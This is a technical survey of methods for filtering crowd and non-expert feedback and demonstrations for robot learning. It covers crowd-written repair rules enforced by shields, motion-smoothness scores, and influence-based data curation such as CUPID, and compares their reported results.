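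In *Speed Over Strategy*, Song (2026) simulated crowds that contain such saboteurs. Across the 8,010 runs, the speed of the steered agent explained 46% to 97% of the variance in how far it strayed from its path, while the method of combining votes explained only 2% to 29%. On a circular path, the best speed was about 2 meters per second regardless of how many saboteurs took part, and at roughly that speed, raising their share from 5% to 40% increased the error by just 9%. With 30% saboteurs, increasing the crowd from 5 participants to 200 cut the error by 28.5% on a circle but by only 2.6% on a zigzag, where Song attributes most of the error to delay in the system.

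A factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the experimenter varied it, so a wide range of speeds will make speed look important. Still, methods that moved the agent at the same effective speed did not differ significantly. For live steering on smooth paths, slowing the robot down may therefore help more than improving the voting method. This would fit with mob's accuracy, since a slower robot gives people more time to undo a mistake. But Song simulated the participants, and real crowds may make errors that a simulation leaves out.

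A mistake in live steering lasts until the next good key press, but a bad rule in a learned policy can cause the same failure every time the situation comes up, when the crowd is no longer there to correct it.

### Rules that repair a learned policy

Van Waveren and colleagues trained a simulated robot in a kitchen where it had everything it needed, then moved it to one where something had changed. It failed to make a salad because there were whole tomatoes but no slices, to bake a cake because the wheat flour had run out, and to deliver coffee because it got stuck on a carpet.

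Twenty-eight Mechanical Turk workers, most with little or no programming experience, wrote an explanation of each robot failure and proposed a rule to prevent it. The session took 28 minutes on average and paid $7. They explained the failure correctly 77% of the time but proposed a correct rule only about 65% of the time. Even people who had written a correct rule struggled to build it out of visual programming blocks.

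A rule takes effect through a shield, a layer between the policy and the robot that checks each action the policy proposes and overrides it if necessary. Let δ(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, and call a state "desired" if it is not a failure. A shield can then do one of these things:

- Refine an action. The shield lets a through if δ(s, a) is desired and otherwise substitutes c(s, a), the replacement that the worker suggested. "Fetch a tomato slice" becomes "fetch a tomato, then chop it".
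- Swap an item. If the wheat flour is in the kitchen, the action stays as it is. If not, the shield inserts the almond flour instead.
- Forbid an action. In state s, the policy may choose only from the actions for which δ(s, a) is desired, which rules out any move onto the carpet.

The robot then retrains with the shield in place, using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each state. When the shield replaces or removes an action, it changes the rewards the robot collects, and therefore the table.

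This setup assumes that the robot can detect a failure and predict which actions lead to it. Someone also has to translate the worker's sentence into a shield, a step the experiments did not automate.

### Sorting the rules by their wording

The 28 people each gave three rules, for a total of 84 answers. Van Waveren and colleagues corrected the spelling, removed capitals and punctuation, and turned each answer into a list of word counts. They compared answers using cosine similarity, which Legion applies to key presses, and used a clustering algorithm to group the most similar ones.

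The average similarity among right answers was 60% to 65%, depending on the task, compared with 25% to 39% among wrong answers. This supports the idea behind agreement filters that people who are wrong tend to make different mistakes.

The gap between right and wrong answers was less clear. In the salad task, wrong answers were on average 43% similar to right ones but only 30% similar to one another, which is understandable because everyone was writing about the same tomato. Word counts could also give low similarity scores to answers that meant the same thing. "Fetch almond flour" and "use an alternative flour" both repair the cake failure but are only 29% similar.

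In the coffee task, the wrong clusters came from workers who had copied parts of the instructions, which made their wrong answers agree with each other. There were too few copied answers to outnumber the right ones, but a crowd with more people looking for easy money could produce a large and very consistent cluster of useless text.

Sorting raised the share of right answers from 65% to 83%. The odds of an answer being right rose by a factor of 2.5, from 1.9:1 to 4.7:1.

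If the same factor held for other crowds, sorting would raise the share of correct answers from 90% to 96% in one crowd and from 40% to 62% in another. The 62% figure is probably too optimistic, because a filter that relies on correct answers being similar and common should get worse as they become rarer.

The 11 wrong answers that got through could do more or less harm depending on how the robot uses the accepted answers. If it picked one at random for each of the three failures, it would get at least one wrong rule about 44% of the time, compared with 72% without sorting.

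But a robot needs only one good rule per failure, and picking a worker's answer at random is a poor way to find it. In each task, most workers proposed a correct rule (71% for the salad and 61% for each of the other two). A majority vote would therefore have repaired all three failures if the system could recognize differently worded answers as the same fix. Van Waveren and colleagues also suggest selecting feedback by majority vote.

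The larger problem is that clustering groups similar answers without showing which groups are right. Two authors had read every answer and marked it right or wrong, agreeing on 98% of the rules. The published clusters carry plus and minus signs, but the paper gives no method for assigning them without the authors' marks. The 83% therefore measures how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones once someone who knows the answers has labeled the clusters.

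In practice, a filter has no answer key. It could accept only the largest cluster, but it would then reject right answers that people had phrased differently, because these formed separate clusters. Alternatively, a person could read one typical answer from each cluster and label the whole cluster. With four clusters per task, this would take 12 judgments instead of 84, but any odd answer in a good cluster would still get through.

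Van Waveren and colleagues accept that similarity only suggests which answers are likely to be right. They propose asking other workers whether a correction makes sense, or rejecting answers that involve actions the robot can't perform. The second check doesn't depend on agreement between workers, and it looks surprisingly strong on their data. In each task, only one wrong answer contained actions available to the robot, so the check would have rejected 26 of the 29 wrong answers, compared with 18 for the clusters. It might also have rejected some right answers, such as "Use an alternative flour", which is good advice but doesn't name anything the robot can fetch.

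### Retraining with right and wrong rules

Of the wrong answers, van Waveren and colleagues could turn only those three into shields. They retrained the robot with each of these shields, with a correct rule, and with no shield. An episode is one attempt at the task, and training has converged when the policy stops improving.

| Task | No shield | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Learned, but more slowly | Converged 30% faster on average | Endless loop of corrections |
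| Cake | Not learned reliably in 500 episodes | Converged after 104 episodes | Endless loop of corrections |
| Coffee | Not learned | Converged after 24 episodes | Converged fastest, with the highest reward |

The correct rules helped. An engineer could repair the coffee policy without a rule by adding a penalty for stepping on the carpet, but this took 25% more episodes and led to more undesirable actions along the way. It also requires someone who knows how to write rewards, and crowd feedback is meant to remove that need.

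The wrong salad rule told the robot to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were still no slices, so the second step failed and triggered the shield again, which sent the robot back for the plate. Retraining did not break this loop. The robot received a small penalty for every step, and a correction counted as one step and ended the episode. Triggering the shield therefore brought a smaller total penalty than searching for a way to make the salad, and the policy learned to trigger it. A large penalty for corrections prevented this, but again an expert had to add it. The wrong cake rule, which ended by fetching the missing wheat flour, caused the same kind of loop.

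These two rules would be easy to detect during retraining. A system could count how many times in a row the shield intervenes, as van Waveren and colleagues suggest, and request more help when the count gets too high.

The wrong coffee rule would be harder to catch because it scored best on the usual measure. Whenever the robot was about to hit the carpet, the shield applied this rule and moved it one tile down, one right and one up. The first correction led straight back to the carpet, but the second brought the robot to the delivery point, and the coffee arrived. The score was high partly because a correction counts as one step however many tiles it covers, while a robot that walks around the carpet uses one step per tile, and partly because the layout happened to suit the rule.

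A filter that scored rules by their reward in this kitchen would have rated the wrong rule above the correct one. Van Waveren and colleagues propose testing each rule in different layouts before accepting it. They also point out that each worker had seen only one example of the failure, so it is unsurprising that some solved only that example.

The researchers did not retrain the robot on the answers that the clusters had accepted in any of these experiments. They built the correct shields from rules they already knew were right, and the wrong ones from the three answers that were executable. The study therefore shows that a rule's quality strongly affects the policy, and that wording carries some information about quality. It is unknown how good a policy would be after training on the filter's output, in which 11 of the 63 answers were wrong.

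As of late 2026, no later study appears to have measured this. Van Waveren (2022), in *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures*, planned a test with a real robot arm that lays a dinner table. Experimenters would deliberately cause failures, such as by putting something where the fork should go, and remote workers would supply corrections, such as placing the fork on the right. This would have tested the rules on a physical machine, but Van Waveren doesn't mention filtering them in the plan.

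The nearest thing to a complete test came slightly earlier and used simulated people. Pek (2022) describes it in the lecture slides *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, using a method that Marta, Pek and colleagues published in 2021. The method adjusts a single number in a shield, such as the closest a robot may come to a person. Users watch examples of the robot's behavior and rate them from "very unsafe" to "very safe". The system converts the ratings into proposed values for the number, combines them with its current estimate, and retrains the policy with the new shield.

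The combination is a weighted average. If the current estimate is μ with variance τ², and n ratings have an average x̄ and variance σ², the new estimate is

(μ/τ² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²).

One example is a simulated moon lander whose main engine should stay below 85% power. Suppose the shield currently allows 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and twenty ratings indicate a limit of 85% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The new limit is 89%. Each rating has little effect, but the limit keeps moving toward 85% as more arrive.

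In this example, the shield still settled on a stable value when half of the simulated feedback was random, although it took more episodes. Averaging largely cancels out random errors, but not errors that people share, such as when everyone watching finds the same safe maneuver frightening.

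## Judging a demonstration by its own motion

Agreement filters multiply the work required for each demonstration because they need several people to respond to the same situation. Motion filters avoid this by using only the recording, which they check for signs of slips and hesitation. If those signs are reliable, a program can score each demonstration in seconds without anyone else watching it.

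Simple checks of this kind are already in use. *AXIS* (2026) describes a platform that collects demonstrations from volunteers through a web browser. The platform rejects recordings in which the robot jumps implausibly far between samples and smooths borderline ones.

### Why hesitation could harm a policy

Part of the argument comes from research on human movement. In a practiced reach, the hand speeds up once and slows down once. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) add in *Learning from the Best* that larger corrective commands to the muscles are noisier, so someone who keeps correcting also moves less smoothly.

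The other part is that inconsistent actions are harder to imitate. Suppose a policy π learns by minimizing the squared difference between its action and the person's. Its expected loss in a state s is then

‖π(s) − μ(s)‖² + Var(a | s),

where μ(s) is the average action people took in that state. Training can only reduce the first term. If half the operators move toward a cup at 10 cm/s and the other half pause at the same point, the best policy moves at 5 cm/s, which nobody did, and its squared error stays at 25 however long it trains. Removing the hesitant demonstrations would remove this error, but it would also leave less data.

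In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) measured how inconsistency between scripted demonstrations of grasping and peg insertion affects the policies trained on them. All of the demonstrations succeeded, but when the path, the gripper's orientation or the timing varied between them, the resulting policies' success rate was 70 percentage points lower on average. This is good evidence that success alone does not make a demonstration useful. But each of the varied demonstrations could still be smooth, and a measure that scores one recording at a time can't detect differences between recordings.

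*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer team, 2026) describes a test on a real two-armed robot that is closer to the problem motion filters try to prevent. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, replacing 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them with recordings that contained pauses and detours. At 80%, the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in its demonstrations but only 45% of the extra jerk, and it took 29% longer to finish. Training therefore smoothed out much of the roughness but kept the detours. The paper does not report more failures.

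### Spectral power

In May 2026, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, proposed scoring a demonstration by its spectral power. A Fourier transform rewrites the recorded position of the robot's hand as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe the broad movement, and fast ones describe tremor and abrupt corrections. If X_d(k) is the strength of wave k along coordinate d, the score is

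W = Σ_d Σ_k |X_d(k)|².

The filter removes the demonstrations with the highest W. Ranking 300 demonstrations takes about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods, one of which estimates each demonstration's influence on the policy.

Sojib and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks, putting a can in its place and a square nut on a peg, using demonstrations from two datasets. Six operators of varying skill provided the demonstrations in robomimic, a widely used dataset introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Fifteen non-experts provided those in Layman2, which are longer and contain more trial and error.

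Removing half the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 58% to 74%. Most of the gain came from Layman2, where policies that received exact object positions went from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on the nut task. On robomimic, changes in success rate ranged from −2 to +9 percentage points.

They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to show a real robot arm how to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune a general-purpose robot policy. Removing 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, and all five policies improved. The researchers did not train a policy on a random subset of the same size in either experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on which demonstrations the filter removed.

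### Spectral arc length and envelope distance

RINSE, the method that Kulkarni and colleagues introduced in April 2026, has two measures. The first, spectral arc length or SAL, uses the hand's speed instead of its position. *Estimating Movement Smoothness From Inertial Measurement Units* explains why this makes sense: a pause is a stretch of zero velocity, so velocity shows it most directly. If L_k is the logarithm of the strength of frequency f_k in the speed recording, then

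SAL = −Σ_k √[(f_k − f_{k−1})² + (L_k − L_{k−1})²].

The score is minus the length of the curve of L plotted against f. Many small corrections tend to make the curve jagged and therefore longer, so a score closer to zero is supposed to mean smoother motion.

The second measure, trajectory-envelope distance or TED, compares a recording with a smoothed copy of itself. It cuts the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and lines up the recording and the curve with dynamic time warping. The score is the average distance between matched poses:

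TED = (1/|P|) Σ d(z_t, z̃_s), over the matched pairs (t, s) in P.

Here z_t is a recorded pose, z̃_s is a pose on the curve, and d combines position and angle. If the hand strays from the curve by 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 cm and its angle matches throughout, TED is 0.8 cm. Cutting at contacts keeps the sudden change of motion in a normal grasp from counting as clumsiness.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained policies on the best-scoring demonstrations and on the full pool. The first three tasks below were simulated, and the last two used a real arm.

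| Task | Kept | All data | SAL | TED | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-arm transport | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% | 46% | – |
| Square nut | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% | 75% | – |
| Hanging a tool | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% | 58% | – |
| Pushing a block | 100 of 200 | 68% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Pick and place | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% | 55% |

The real-robot results are the most persuasive because they include a comparison with random subsets, which both measures clearly beat. But each policy had only 25 trials, so the block-pushing gain with TED was from 17 successes to 22.

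### Scoring a smooth and a hesitant reach

Suppose two operators each have to move a hand 7 cm along a line while a system records its position once a second. One reaches smoothly, and the other pauses, backs up, overshoots and returns.

| | Smooth reach | Hesitant reach |
|---|---|---|
| Positions (cm) | 0, 2, 5, 7, 7 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, 7, 8, 7 |
| Distance traveled | 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Spectral power W | 635 | 1,836 |
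| SAL | −2.01 | −2.97 |
| Mean jerk | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The smooth reach ranks first on both W and SAL. Mean jerk, the average size of the change in acceleration from one step to the next, is the same for both reaches because the operator making the smooth reach starts and stops more quickly.

W can be calculated without a Fourier transform. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, show that it is exactly

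W = T Σ_t ‖x(t)‖²,

where T is the number of samples and x(t) is the hand's position at time t. For the smooth reach, this is 5 × (0 + 4 + 25 + 49 + 49) = 635. Adding up the power at all frequencies discards the information about which frequencies were strong, so the order of the positions makes no difference. If the hand lurches through the same positions in the order 0, 7, 2, 7, 5, W is still 635.

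Slow movement also raises W. If the first operator makes the same smooth reach at half speed, through 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, W is 2,027, worse than for the hesitant reach.

The robot's hand is usually far from the origin of its coordinate system, so its distance from the origin varies little and W depends mostly on T². If the origin is 50 cm behind the start of the reach, the hesitant operator's W is 3.2 times the smooth operator's, close to (9/5)² = 3.24.

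SAL has a different problem, which is that it does not always give smoother motion a better score. If the hand stands still and then covers all 7 cm in one second, which a real arm can't quite do, the speeds are 0, 0, 7 and 0. Every frequency is then equally strong, so the curve is flat and SAL is −0.50, the best score a recording of that length can get.

### How much of the score is duration

On robomimic's square-nut task, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between ranking the demonstrations by W and ranking them by duration. When each filter kept half the demonstrations, both kept the same 150.

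Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, found much the same for SAL. SAL's sum has more terms in a longer recording, and noise makes each term add something. Bassi measured how well SAL separated robomimic's better operators from its worse ones on the can task, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good demonstration scores better than a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). SAL scored 0.952 and duration alone scored 0.957.

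Among 40 demonstrations of similar duration, SAL's score fell to 0.628, while mean jerk's rose from 0.584 on the full set to 0.896. Only seven of those 40 came from worse operators, but mean jerk's score also rose to 0.896 in a similar comparison on the nut task.

Duration is still useful. Robomimic's worse operators took 304 steps on average to place the can, against 143 for the better ones, and its creators call length a proxy for quality. Xu and colleagues found that training on the shortest half of the nut demonstrations gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 77.6% for the half with the least jerk.

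But training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%. None of the tested filters was significantly better than using everything, although gains of a few points remain possible. The filters can therefore choose a good subset when a team has to train on fewer demonstrations, but it is less clear that a team that can use them all should discard any.

Some of the larger gains in earlier work may come from how researchers measured success. Xu and colleagues first reported the best result from several points during training, with 50 rollouts at each. Keeping the shortest 75% of the nut demonstrations then appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the same training runs at the end, with 200 rollouts each, success went from 80.5% to 79.5%. They did not test Layman2, where spectral power gave its largest gains, so filtering may still help more with less skilled operators.

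Bassi also tried the measures on 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, of which 18% succeeded. All of them lasted 150 steps, so duration couldn't separate successes from failures. A policy trained on the half that TED rated best succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half and 89% for the successful attempts alone. Many failed attempts hovered near the can, a motion that a smooth curve fits easily, while successful ones made the large movements needed to grasp and carry it. With a different kind of policy, filtering by jerk raised success from 12% to 21%, so a filter's value also depends on the kind of policy being trained.

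This test goes beyond what Kulkarni and colleagues recommend, because they assume that someone has already removed the failed attempts. Bassi also had to rebuild TED from its published description.

### Comparing a demonstration with the rest of the pool

An earlier method, from *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024), looks for demonstrations that a policy has trouble imitating. Sojib and Begum collected the Layman dataset for this purpose. It contains 1,200 demonstrations from 15 lay users, covering three simulated tasks and two real ones (closing a drawer and moving a spoon into a cup). The users steered the robot by tilting a phone. Some struggled but finished, and others failed. An expert and some of the users also made deliberate mistakes, such as throwing the spoon on the table.

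Their detector, BED, gives each demonstration i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains a policy and the weights together. It minimizes

c Σᵢ wᵢEᵢ + q Σᵢ wᵢ‖Z − ζᵢ‖ + k(mN − Σᵢ wᵢ)².

Eᵢ is the policy's average squared error on demonstration i. ζᵢ is a numerical description of the demonstration's path, and Z is the weighted average of those descriptions. N is the number of demonstrations, m is the share that the user expects to be correct, and c, q and k set the importance of each term. Lowering the weight of an unusual demonstration reduces the first two terms, while the last term keeps BED from setting every weight to zero. After training, BED rounds the weights and discards the demonstrations whose weight is zero.

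This is partly an agreement filter, because it assumes that most demonstrations are correct and resemble each other. Unlike a vote, though, it doesn't need several people to demonstrate the task from exactly the same starting point.

In the main tests, 20% of the demonstrations were wrong and BED removed 20%. When the wrong demonstrations came from users who had failed the task, it missed 15 of 104. It missed 27 of 104 deliberate mistakes. Sojib and Begum's explanation is that the expert's deliberate mistakes had the wrong goal but moved as efficiently as correct demonstrations. Filtering out the failed demonstrations improved the policy on every task:

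| Task | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 71% | 90% |
| Place a can | 59% | 67% |
| Square nut | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer (real) | 0% | 100% |
| Move a spoon (real) | 20% | 100% |

However, the correct demonstrations came from an expert, so BED was separating expert recordings from novices' failures. Telling a novice's good demonstrations from the same novice's bad ones is probably harder.

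### Smooth demonstrations of the wrong action

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) tested whether such scores detect the most damaging mistakes. A scripted controller in a simple simulator carried an object to a goal, and Bedi planted defects in 40% of its demonstrations. Some defects were small disturbances, which were shaky actions, a tremor, a recording cut short or a detour. Others were structural, with the gripper opening while the arm was carrying the object. That is the wrong action at a decisive moment, but it doesn't necessarily make the arm's movement rougher.

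Bedi compared seven scorers. Five used only the actions, each measuring smoothness, length, variation (entropy), how unusual a summary of the actions was (isolation forest), or a combination of such features. The other two also used the robot's states. Nearest neighbors measured how far a demonstration was from the most similar ones, and trajectory alignment compared it with the pool as a whole. The last column shows how often policies succeeded after each scorer filtered the early-release data.

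| Scorer | AUROC, small disturbances | AUROC, early release | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Length | 0.63 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Combination | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27% |

The policy succeeded 36% of the time when trained without filtering and 63% when trained on only clean demonstrations. Filtering with nearest neighbors recovered 12 of those 27 percentage points, while no action-only scorer clearly helped. Smoothness scores tended to be higher for the early releases than for the clean demonstrations. Policies trained on the demonstrations selected by smoothness did worst, but with three training runs per scorer, their drop below 36% could be chance.

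Isolation forest raised success on the small disturbances from 55% to 71%, close to the 72% reached with clean data. Bedi acknowledges choosing the defects so that one kind would show up in the actions and the other only in the states. The action-only scorers' failure on early release is therefore partly a result of the test's design, and it does not indicate how often real operators make such mistakes.

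Bedi's companion paper, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), repeats the early-release test in a more realistic simulator, with 64 defective demonstrations and 16 clean ones. The defective recordings ran for 500 steps and the clean ones for about 325, so five of the scorers initially separated them perfectly. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, most of this separation disappeared. The best detector was then the one that measured when the gripper opened, with an AUROC of 0.804, but curating with it produced a policy that succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 90% for trajectory alignment, which had an AUROC of 0.638.

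The setup makes this hard to interpret, although it looks like strong evidence that detecting bad demonstrations is different from improving a policy. Each filter kept 60 demonstrations when only 16 clean ones existed, so at least 73% of every filtered training set was still defective. It is unclear why one of these sets produced a policy almost as good as the one trained on clean data, which scored 93%, when the policy trained on the unfiltered pool, which was 80% defective, scored 3%. Trajectory alignment also used known clean demonstrations as its reference, which a team with an unsorted pool wouldn't have.

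### A different measure for each phase

An early release affects only the lift, so it seems sensible to divide the task into phases and use the most informative measure in each. Bedi (2026) tried this in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* on three simulated tasks, each divided into approach, descend, lift and transport. The filter ranked the demonstrations within each phase and averaged the four ranks. Bedi compared this filter with using the same measure in every phase and with scoring the whole recording.

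| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different measure per phase | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| Same measure in every phase | 91% | 83% | 48% |
| One score for the whole recording | 92% | 58% | 31% |

Choosing a measure for each phase was never the best method. According to Bedi, this is because averaging the ranks across phases dilutes the one useful rank. For example, a defective demonstration might rank at 0.1 out of 1 for the lift but 0.9 in the other three phases, while a clean one ranks at 0.9 for the lift and 0.5 elsewhere. Their averages are 0.7 and 0.6, so the filter scores the defective one higher.

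The explanation is plausible, but the results varied widely. On the second task, filtering by a score for the whole recording gave anywhere from 0% to 100% success in five training runs and averaged less than the 64% average from unfiltered data. Bedi also writes that no two tasks shared a best measure for any phase, but the paper's table shows several that did. The experiment gives little reason to adopt phase-by-phase filtering, though it doesn't rule it out for defects spread over several phases.

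### What defenders can reply

Sojib and colleagues call spectral power a proxy for quality in "motion-dominated manipulation tasks", and they accept that a smooth demonstration can fail. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise describe smoothness as necessary but not sufficient. Sojib and colleagues think novices' data suffers mainly from erratic trial and error, and the gains on Layman2 are consistent with that.

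Planted early releases are also a somewhat unfair test of RINSE. A demonstration that drops the object halfway fails the task, so the success check that RINSE assumes would remove it before anyone measured its smoothness. This requires a reliable check, which is easy to write in a simulator but harder in an unfamiliar kitchen. The check also wouldn't catch a demonstration that reaches the goal smoothly but in an unacceptable way, such as carrying a full cup over a laptop.

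## Judging contributions by the policy's own experience

A demonstration can complete the task, look smooth and match what most people did, and still teach the robot a strategy that fails. In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Of 120 successful demonstrations, 80 slid the bin into place and 40 first picked it up and put it down in front of the shelf. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change that was not visible on camera, and sliding became unreliable. Because the policy had learned to always slide the bin, it failed every time. A success check would have kept all 120 demonstrations, and an agreement filter would have favored the sliding ones, which were also smoother.

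*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which reports this experiment, argues that a filter should instead measure how each demonstration affects the policy's success. On this view, a contribution is bad only if it makes the policy worse, so it may be right to keep a clumsy recovery and discard a flawless motion that the robot can't reproduce.

### Predicting the effect of removing a demonstration

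Removing a demonstration, retraining the policy and comparing success rates is a direct but impractical way to measure that demonstration's effect. With 300 demonstrations, this takes 300 extra training runs, and the results would be mostly noise. If two policies each succeed about 80% of the time in 500 rollouts, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Removing one demonstration out of 300 would probably change the success rate by much less than that.

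An influence function estimates the change without retraining. It calculates what would happen if training gave the demonstration slightly more weight. Let z be the demonstration, ℓ(z) the policy's loss on it, θ the policy's parameters, and f the quantity of interest, such as the success rate. Then

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The terms are easiest to understand from right to left.

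- ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction makes the policy imitate z more closely.
- H is the Hessian, the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. Where the curvature is high, a small move makes the policy fit the other demonstrations much worse. Multiplying by H⁻¹ therefore shrinks the change in those directions.
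- ∇f(θ) describes how f changes as each parameter changes, and so converts the change in parameters into a change in success.

Each of n demonstrations has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. Removing one takes that weight away, so the predicted change in f is −1/n times the influence.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the speed at which it pushes a box. Four people demonstrate the push at 10 cm/s and a fifth at 20 cm/s. Minimizing the squared error gives their average, 12 cm/s. If every extra cm/s lowers the success rate by 5 points, ∇f is −5. For the fast demonstration, ∇ℓ is 2 × (12 − 20) = −16, and H is 2. The influence is −(−5) × ½ × (−16) = −40, so removing that demonstration should raise the success rate by 40/5 = 8 points. Retraining on the other four gives 10 cm/s and a gain of 10 points. The estimate is too low because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and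 this demonstration is a fifth of the data. With 300 demonstrations, the estimate would be less than 1% too low.

A real success rate is harder to differentiate because it depends on how objects slide and fall. Agia and colleagues get around this with a standard step from reinforcement learning. They run the policy m times and give each rollout τ a return R(τ) of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The score of a demonstration is then

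score = (1/m) Σ_τ [R(τ)/T] Σ Σ A((s′, a′), (s, a)).

The inner sums cover every state-action pair (s′, a′) in the rollout and every pair (s, a) in the demonstration, and T is the number of steps. A is the influence formula with f set to log π(a′ | s′). It estimates how much more likely the policy would be to repeat action a′ if training gave more weight to the demonstrated action a. The physics doesn't appear in the formula because the policy's parameters affect only which actions the robot chooses, not what happens afterward.

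A demonstration therefore scores well if it supports the actions in successful rollouts and badly if it supports those in failed ones. This works even when every rollout fails. All of the bin policy's rollouts failed by sliding, which lowered the scores of the sliding demonstrations. Policies trained on the demonstrations that CUPID chose succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

### Approximations for neural networks

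For a network with 24 million parameters, H would have 576 trillion entries. CUPID avoids this by compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then estimates H from the compressed gradients alone, so the matrix has only 16 million entries.

The experiments needed another approximation because they used diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into an action. The probability π(a′ | s′) is difficult to calculate for such a policy. Agia and colleagues tried using the training loss in its place, but the demonstrated moments with the most influence rarely resembled the moments in the rollout, so they used the squared size of the network's noise prediction instead. Research on image generators had found that this measure, which they admit may seem counterintuitive, predicts the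 effect of removing training data better than the loss does.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which may not hold for large networks. CUPID scores a group of demonstrations by adding up their individual scores, which ignores interactions between them. For example, two near-duplicates can each look dispensable even though the policy needs one of them. Agia and colleagues list this as a limitation. Because the scores rely on so many approximations, they have to be judged by how well policies perform when trained on the data chosen with them.

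### CUPID's results and an outside test

In another real-robot task, the arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another lay on top of it. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 showed a horizontal pull. The policy learned to associate the white background with horizontal pulls, so it often pulled horizontally when there was a second book on top and dropped that book. Filtering with CUPID raised the policy's success rate from 44% to 84% (11 to 21 of 25 trials). DemInf, a method that scores demonstrations without running the policy, gave almost no improvement.

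In simulation, the benefit depended heavily on the task. For lifting a block, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. On the difficult two-arm transport task, adding a second score for consistency produced a policy that was better than the official one, though it was trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations. (The same addition ruined the result on the bin task, where it favored sliding.) On the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

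Xu and colleagues, who had found that spectral power mostly measures duration, also tested their own implementation of CUPID on the square-nut task.

| Demonstrations kept | CUPID | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 300 | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| 150 of 300 | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| 225 of 300 | 82.0% | 76.3% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | 79.7% |

None of CUPID's advantages over a random subset was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The plausible effect of keeping 225 demonstrations instead of all of them ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. But a large benefit was unlikely on this task, because Agia and colleagues had found that nearly every demonstration helps on it. Xu and colleagues did not test CUPID on the transport task.

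The instability they found in the rankings is more worrying. They trained three scoring policies on the same data, ran each 100 times, and got three rankings with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31. The top 75 demonstrations in two of these rankings had about 28 in common, whereas two random selections of 75 would share about 19.

Agia and colleagues argue that the scores only need to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, and that the ranking settles after 25 to 50 rollouts on easier tasks and 50 to 100 on transport. However, their evidence is the average quality of the chosen demonstrations, which can stay the same even when different demonstrations are chosen. They also expect averaging the scores of several policies to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of three policies for the results above.

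### Comparing demonstrations with a few good ones

*Quality over Quantity* (QoQ), by Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), can work without rollouts. Given a small set of demonstrations that someone has chosen as good, it scores the others by how much they should reduce the policy's loss on that set.

They drop the Hessian, scale every gradient to length 1, and compare gradients directly. If g(s, a) is the scaled gradient for one demonstrated action, its score is

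max g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a), over all pairs (s′, a′) in the good set.

The score is close to 1 if learning the action changes the policy in the same direction as learning some good action does. Lee and colleagues take the maximum because an average would also include comparisons between a grasp and every moment of reaching and carrying, which are little help in judging the grasp. They then average the scores over each demonstration and keep or reject the whole demonstration. When they selected individual actions instead, the filter kept too many similar moments of grasping and too little of everything else.

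The simulated test mixed 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in the correct bin, with ten successes as the good set. The real-robot test mixed 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana. After filtering, 99.4% of the simulated data and 83.6% of the real data came from successful attempts, up from 55% and 59%. The resulting policies succeeded 99.2% of the time in simulation and 86.7% on the real robot. The best baselines, which select demonstrations whose images or movements resemble those in the good set, reached 76.0% and 56.7%.

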